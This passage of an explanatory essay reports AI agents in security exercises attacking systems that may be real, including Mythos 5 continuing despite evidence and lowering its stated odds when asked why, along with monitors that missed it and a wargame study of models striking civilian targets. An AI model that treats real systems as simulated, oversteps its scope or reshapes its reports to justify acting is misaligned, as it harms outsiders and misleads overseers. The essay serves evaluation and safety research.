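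In other experiments, the investigators replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that the computer was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it started looking for a simulated alternative. When questioned at one point, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though even 2% would have been too high under the threshold that applied to demolishing a house.

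In one of the other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In the other incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

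### Why the models should have doubted the prompt

A prompt can contain both orders and claims of fact. "Find the hidden file" is an order, which the person running the exercise is entitled to give. "You have no internet access" is a claim, and including it in the prompt doesn't disable the connection. Like any record written before the run, it can be wrong from the start or go out of date.

A model should still give a lot of weight to the prompt's claim that it is in a simulation, since evaluators are usually right about their own tests. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then finds five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds are now 243 (3⁵) to 99 in favour of the real internet, a probability of 71%.

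If the model considers a perfect replica, evidence can't decide between the explanations, because the replica would look exactly like the real internet. As with the two rules for MGM-15, the model can only compare how plausible each explanation was to begin with. An evaluator is far more likely to misconfigure a network than to copy the whole internet. The models could also test the prompt's claim that they had "no internet access". Once they reached what looked like the internet, that claim was either false or true only in a strained sense, so they had good reason to trust the rest of the description less.

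Dropping instructions whenever something in the agent's surroundings contradicts them would be dangerous, though, because an attacker could plant the contradiction. An agent that mistakes a simulated system for a real one stops and asks, which takes some of the evaluators' time, but if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one, strangers get hurt. So fairly weak evidence should be enough to make an agent pause, but it should need strong confirmation before it treats a message such as "this is only a test" as permission to do anything.

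An agent also needs the option to stop. In another set of replays, the investigators told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then ended the task within four turns every time its assigned target went offline.

Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it was told immediately before its next action that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since being told. The original prompts hadn't specified the scope. Stating the scope can also matter in ordinary work. Rashidi cites an experiment in which removing an explicit statement of scope raised the rate of unrequested actions by the coding agent Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%.

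Automatic monitoring has a related weakness. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. According to Anthropic, newer monitors that block actions as they happen catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

### Targets in a simulated war

Militaries already use language models in planning software such as Maven, so it matters how the models choose targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models play out a fictional air war. Each model completed 30 runs. In each run, it controlled six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets.

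The main measures are simple counts of civilian and dual-use strikes per run.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A run allows up to 252 actions, so civilian strikes were a small share, but the lawful number is zero. Models chose them more often as the war went on, in 2.5% of the first four turns and 25.3% of the last five. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike a harm score, based on deaths in three of the deadliest comparable events of the past decade. The average score rose from 16.5 to 27.7 over the same periods. The models may get less careful over a long run, or they may be responding to a worsening war, and the design can't separate these explanations.

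These are old models, and Drinkall concedes that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged violence. There is also no human comparison. But confusion can't explain the civilian strikes, because the list given to the models describes the attack on a refugee camp as causing extensive civilian harm.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge status, because no object's status changes during a run. Its list contains types of target rather than particular buildings, so a hospital is always civilian, a weapons factory is always military, and soldiers can't move into a school or leave it. The problem is clearest for dual-use targets such as railway stations. The list doesn't include how the enemy is using a particular station or what destroying it would gain at that point in the war, so nobody could say which of the roughly 16 dual-use strikes per run would have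 been lawful.

### What a test of agents would have to vary

A better test would change each object's status over time. For example, soldiers might enter a school on turn 5 and leave on turn 9, but the agent might not receive the report of their departure until turn 11. The test could then score the agent's actions on turn 10, when its information is wrong, separately from its actions on turn 12.

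Changing one thing at a time would show which part of the judgment fails. For the email about the budget, a basic set of cases might look like this:

| What happens | Correct action | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Send | Stopping for no reason |
| Another person, not due to receive the budget, loses access after the check | Send | Treating every change as relevant |
| Priya loses access before the check | Don't send | Relying on an old copy of the list |
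| Priya loses access after the check | Don't send | Acting on the old check |
| Priya regains access after the check | Send | Updating only towards refusal |
| The company changes the rule on who may see budgets | Depends on the new rule | Applying the old rule |
| The list is unavailable | Ask | Guessing |

The cases where the agent should send are as important as the cases where it should not, because without them an agent that never sends anything would get a perfect score.

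Open-ended work adds conditions that are harder to tabulate. Sometimes a message announces the change, and sometimes the agent has to infer it, as in the STALE benchmark. The change can come on the third step or the three-hundredth, and the results on fading reminders suggest that the timing matters a lot. The action may be reversible or not, and checking may take little effort or a lot. The prompt's description of the situation should sometimes be false. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

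That last condition is hard to test safely. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If every test is a simulation, a model that always assumes it is in one will be right in every test. A partial solution is to build tests in two layers, where some computers belong to the exercise and others stand in for outsiders' machines, so that the model can't decide whether it may touch them just by recognizing that they are simulated.

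The score should also cover the state the agent stores. Ding and colleagues propose a protocol that examines this state after each event, including whether the agent can recover from a mistake, instead of grading only its answers. For example, an agent could decline to email Priya but keep her on a saved list that it will use next week.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If an agent passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The browser defence's 140 runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 2%, or even higher, because ten runs of the same case are not really independent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.
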